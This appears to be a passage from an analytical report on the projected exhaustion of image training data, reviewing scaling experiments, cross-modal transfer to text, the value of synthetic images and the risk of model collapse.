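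Past growth in the record image dataset size doesn't settle which rate to use. The record rose from about a million images in 2016 to 100 billion in 2025, around 3.6-fold a year, which is almost as fast as text. But much of that growth came from moving beyond ImageNet, which was tiny compared with what the web could supply, and developers can't repeat that step. If the record had doubled every year since WebLI-100B, it would have reached about 350 billion images by December 2026, and none of the later datasets described here is close to that size.

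A growth rate of 22% is hard to defend after WebLI-100B, and the assumption that image datasets grow as fast as text datasets is no better supported. The most reasonable range for the exhaustion year is therefore the early to middle 2030s, assuming developers keep collecting as many images as the scaling laws recommend and have access to all 10 trillion photos, most of which are private.

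## Whether running out would slow progress, and what synthetic images can replace

Running out of images in the 2030s would matter only if developers still gained something from training on the last few trillion. The best evidence on this comes from Wang and colleagues' experiments with WebLI-100B.

### What ten times more images added

Wang and colleagues trained models to match pictures with their captions, using 1, 10 or 100 billion image-text pairs. The two smaller sets were random samples of the largest. Every model processed 100 billion examples, so training went through the smallest set 100 times, the middle one ten times or the largest once, depending on which set the model used. This kept the computing power equal and changed only the number of different images.

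The table gives error rates, in percent, for the largest of their three model sizes.

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (naming the object) | 29.6 | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (naming the object in tiny pictures) | 23.5 | 19.8 | 21.4 |
| COCO (finding the right caption) | 48.6 | 42.0 | 42.5 |
| Landmarks | 48.1 | 40.1 | 38.8 |
| Dollar Street (where a household photo comes from) | 64.6 | 59.1 | 53.7 |

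Going from 1 to 10 billion pairs improved results on every test here, but going from 10 to 100 billion made little difference on the standard benchmarks, which mostly show Western subjects. Wang and colleagues found that the second difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.9). If the extra data had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 90% of the time.

Models improved significantly on tests of cultural diversity (p = 0.002). The middle-sized model's accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. Models also improved more in languages that are rare online, such as Telugu, than in common ones. Telugu makes up 0.036% of the data, or about 3.6 million of 10 billion pairs and 36 million of 100 billion.

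For common subjects, repeating 10 billion pairs ten times worked about as well as collecting 90 billion new ones. Ten billion images are a thousandth of a stock of 10 trillion, so the benefit of adding new images may shrink long before the stock runs out. Models still need larger datasets to learn rare subjects, although developers can get part of the benefit without collecting new pairs. When Wang and colleagues showed the models existing pairs in seven rare languages more often, results improved in those languages and got slightly worse in the common ones.

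Filtering gives developers another reason to stop adding data before it runs out. Wang and colleagues used an existing model to select 5 billion image-text pairs whose text matched the picture well. Models trained on these pairs did better on the standard tests than models trained on an unfiltered English sample of the same size, but worse on cultural diversity. Developers who judge models by the standard tests would therefore gain more from filtering their data than from adding to it.

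The experiment's largest models had around 600 million parameters, but the compute projection assumes that developers will train far larger ones. Wang and colleagues argue that model size didn't limit the results, since the same models improved on the cultural tests. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show how a model a thousand times larger would use the extra images. Models that generate images may also need more data than models that match images with captions.

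### Whether images can make up for scarce text

Running out of text would be less of a problem if models could learn the same things from pictures. Villalobos and colleagues raised this possibility in 2022 and noted that it would in effect merge the separate data stocks into one. In 2024, Epoch AI still found too little research to say whether it would work, but two sets of experiments from 2026 suggest that it mostly doesn't.

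In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of otherwise identical models on the same 250 billion tokens of plain text and the same captions and illustrated documents. For one model in each pair, they replaced the content of every image with blank padding. If pictures could substitute for text, the model trained with them should have become better at predicting ordinary text than the other.

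Across the model sizes and amounts of computing power tested, the difference in error on plain text ranged from −0.095% to +0.128% and averaged close to zero. Average scores on 15 language benchmarks were also about the same.

Training on pictures did help with spatial reasoning, even when the questions were entirely in words. The largest model scored 44.3% on these questions when trained with pictures and 39.9% when trained without them. The gains were most consistent in tasks such as following a route or planning how to stack blocks. Pictures can therefore improve some of a model's abilities in text, but the benefit is narrow. The largest model used only 3 billion parameters at a time, so larger models could still benefit more broadly.

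Tong and colleagues compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with one that also trained on 520 billion tokens of video. The second model predicted web text at least as well as the first, but did slightly worse on another collection of text. Adding captioned images instead of video worsened text prediction more. Tong and colleagues suspect this was because captions are written differently from ordinary text.

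This result shows only that video does no harm, though it is sometimes taken as good news for the data shortage. The second model trained on twice as many tokens but was hardly any better at predicting text. Another 520 billion tokens of text would almost certainly have helped more. The models also used partly separate parameters for text and vision, which protects language ability but may limit how much one kind of data helps with the other.

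These experiments don't show the gains in language that Epoch AI's tenfold larger data supply depends on. Transcribing speech is a more direct way to get text from video.

Using other data to improve visual skills looks more promising. Tong and colleagues trained models on 20 billion tokens of questions about pictures and 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or plain text. Each answered such questions better than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of questions alone. In robot navigation, replacing half of the robot footage with general video also improved the results, and performance levelled off when only 1% of the training data came from robots. Developers who run short of specialised footage can therefore use general data for much of the training.

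### Why generated pictures are hard to check

Developers could also make new images instead of collecting them. Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2022 that synthetic data could make the stock of data "virtually infinite", but they were unsure how useful it would be or what it would cost.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that using synthetic data would roughly double the computing power needed to train a language model, since generating the data would take about as much as training on it. It also argued that synthetic data could be useful because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A developer can generate many candidate programs, run tests on them and keep only those that pass. Similarly, a checker can find errors in a mathematical solution.

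Pictures have no equivalent test. Software can check whether a picture contains a bird, but it can tell whether the wing markings are right for the species only if it has already learned them from real birds. The collection of pictures also has to be varied enough. A thousand flawless pictures of dogs on lawns would each pass inspection but teach a model little about dogs in snow.

Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) show in *When Pretty Isn't Useful* that the usual checks on synthetic images can be badly misleading. They used 13 image generators released between 2022 and 2025 to make training sets of 100,000 pictures in 200 categories, then trained a classifier on each set and tested it on real photos. Classifiers trained on pictures from newer generators tended to be less accurate, even though the pictures looked better.

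The newer generators scored higher on standard measures of how well a picture matches its prompt. But when the prompt was only the category name, higher scores were associated with worse training data. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that newer models produce a narrower range of attractive pictures, with less realistic textures. A developer who kept only the pictures with the best scores could therefore make the training set worse.

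More detailed prompts helped, but Adamkiewicz and colleagues wrote them by describing real photos from the training set. A developer who had run out of real photos couldn't get new prompts that way.

### How much generated images add

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, had already measured how the value of generated images changes with scale. They used Stable Diffusion to generate an image from the caption of each of up to 371 million photos, then trained models on the photos, the generated images or both. The table shows the models' average accuracy, in percent, on 15 sets of images they had not trained on.

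| Number of captions | Generated images only | Real images only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.9 | 9.9 | 16.5 |
| 16 million | 33.9 | 49.8 | 51.9 |
| 371 million | 48.8 | 65.7 | 66.1 |

The model trained on 371 million generated images did slightly worse than the one trained on 16 million real images, despite using more than 20 times as many images.

Adding generated images to real ones raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points with a million captions, but by only 0.4 points with 371 million. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to replace real images once they run out, because datasets would by then be thousands of times larger than that. Generated images are most useful to people who have few real ones. Fan and colleagues also found that generated images can beat real photos when the test pictures look very different from the training photos, as sketches do.

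In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) asked whether generated images add anything to the images the generator learned from. In one of five tasks, a model began with 64.9% accuracy at recognising types of aircraft. Training it on 139,000 images from Stable Diffusion raised its accuracy to 68.7%. Training it on the same number of real images, selected from the dataset Stable Diffusion had learned from, raised it to 82.7%. Real images also matched or beat generated ones on the other four tasks.

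The result makes sense, because everything Stable Diffusion can show about an aircraft comes from its training data, and it sometimes gets the details wrong. But researchers can select more real pictures only while some remain unused. After the exhaustion year, generated images would help only if they added something to a complete set of real ones. The last row of Fan and colleagues' table is closer to that situation, and it shows a very small gain.

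Better methods may make synthetic images more useful. *GMAIL* (2026) treats generated pictures as a separate kind of data and trains the model to align them with real ones. This improved captioning, and image search results kept improving as the training data grew. Geng and colleagues suggest generating object combinations that don't appear in the original dataset and so can't be obtained by selecting pictures from it.

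Simulators avoid part of the problem because they don't have to be trained on the same photos. In a simulated street, the program places every car and pedestrian, so it can label them exactly and create dangerous situations that cameras rarely record. Researchers have long used such images to train models for driving and robotics. Simulated scenes may still look or behave differently from real ones, so developers need real footage to test the models. That footage may become plentiful, at least for driving. Villalobos and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that widespread self-driving cars would record an unprecedented amount of road video.

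### Training image models on their own output

Besides adding little, generated images could do harm. Model collapse happens when each new model learns from the output of the one before:

1. A developer trains a model on real photos, and it learns an imperfect version of what they show.
2. The model generates a limited number of pictures, and some rare subjects don't appear among them.
3. The next model trains on those pictures. It can't learn the missing subjects, and it copies the first model's errors.
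4. The developer repeats the process, so more subjects disappear and the errors build up.

Suppose that one picture in a thousand shows an igloo. A random set of 1,000 generated pictures has a 37% chance of containing no igloos. If the next model trains only on a set without igloos, it won't learn to generate them, and neither will later models trained only on its output.

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that image models also increasingly copy their training pictures instead of producing new ones as the generated pictures become less varied. Selecting a more varied set of generated pictures for each round of training prevented this in the paper's experiments.

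Many of the alarming results come from experiments that discard the real photos after the first round. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. Developers have no reason to do this, because they can keep the photos they already have. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that the damage stays limited if developers add generated data to the earlier data instead of replacing it.

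*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) goes further and proves when collapse disappears in a simple case. The model estimates the average and spread of data that follow a bell curve. Each round adds a mixture of new real data and the model's own output, with nothing to mark which is which, to the data from all earlier rounds. The estimates still converge on the true values as long as a fixed share of the new data, however small, is real.

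Learning is very slow, though, if only a small share of the new data is real. If less than half of the new data is generated, the squared error in the estimated average halves each time the total amount of data doubles, as it would with purely real data. If 90% is generated, the total has to grow about 32-fold to halve the squared error. Turgeman and Tirer also retrained an image generator on different mixtures of small real and generated pictures, and the results fitted this pattern.

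The proof doesn't carry over directly to large image models, which make errors that more data may not remove. It also assumes a continuing supply of new real data. That assumption seems safe for photos, since people would keep taking them after the exhaustion year. A developer who keeps the old photos and adds new ones can therefore manage the risk of collapse. But even in Turgeman and Tirer's model, all the improvement comes from the real data, so generated images don't replace real ones even when they do no lasting damage.

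### Generated images in the stock

Images uploaded to the internet now include generated pictures as well as those made by people, and the 2022 estimate of the stock doesn't separate the two. Any figure for the generated share is uncertain because, as Turgeman and Tirer note, nobody has a reliable way to detect generated content.

The exhaustion year doesn't depend much on this share if datasets grow quickly. If half of all new images were generated and replaced photos, the human-made stock would grow by about 4% a year instead of 8%. For a dataset that doubles every year, exhaustion would come about six months before the 2032 date calculated earlier. For one that grows by 22% a year, it would come in 2054 instead of 2063.

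Older photos limit the effect, because image generators only became widely available in 2022. At 8% annual growth, about 8 of the 10 trillion images in 2025 would date from 2022 or earlier. Even if nobody had uploaded a real photo since then, a dataset that doubled every year would not use up those 8 trillion until 2031.
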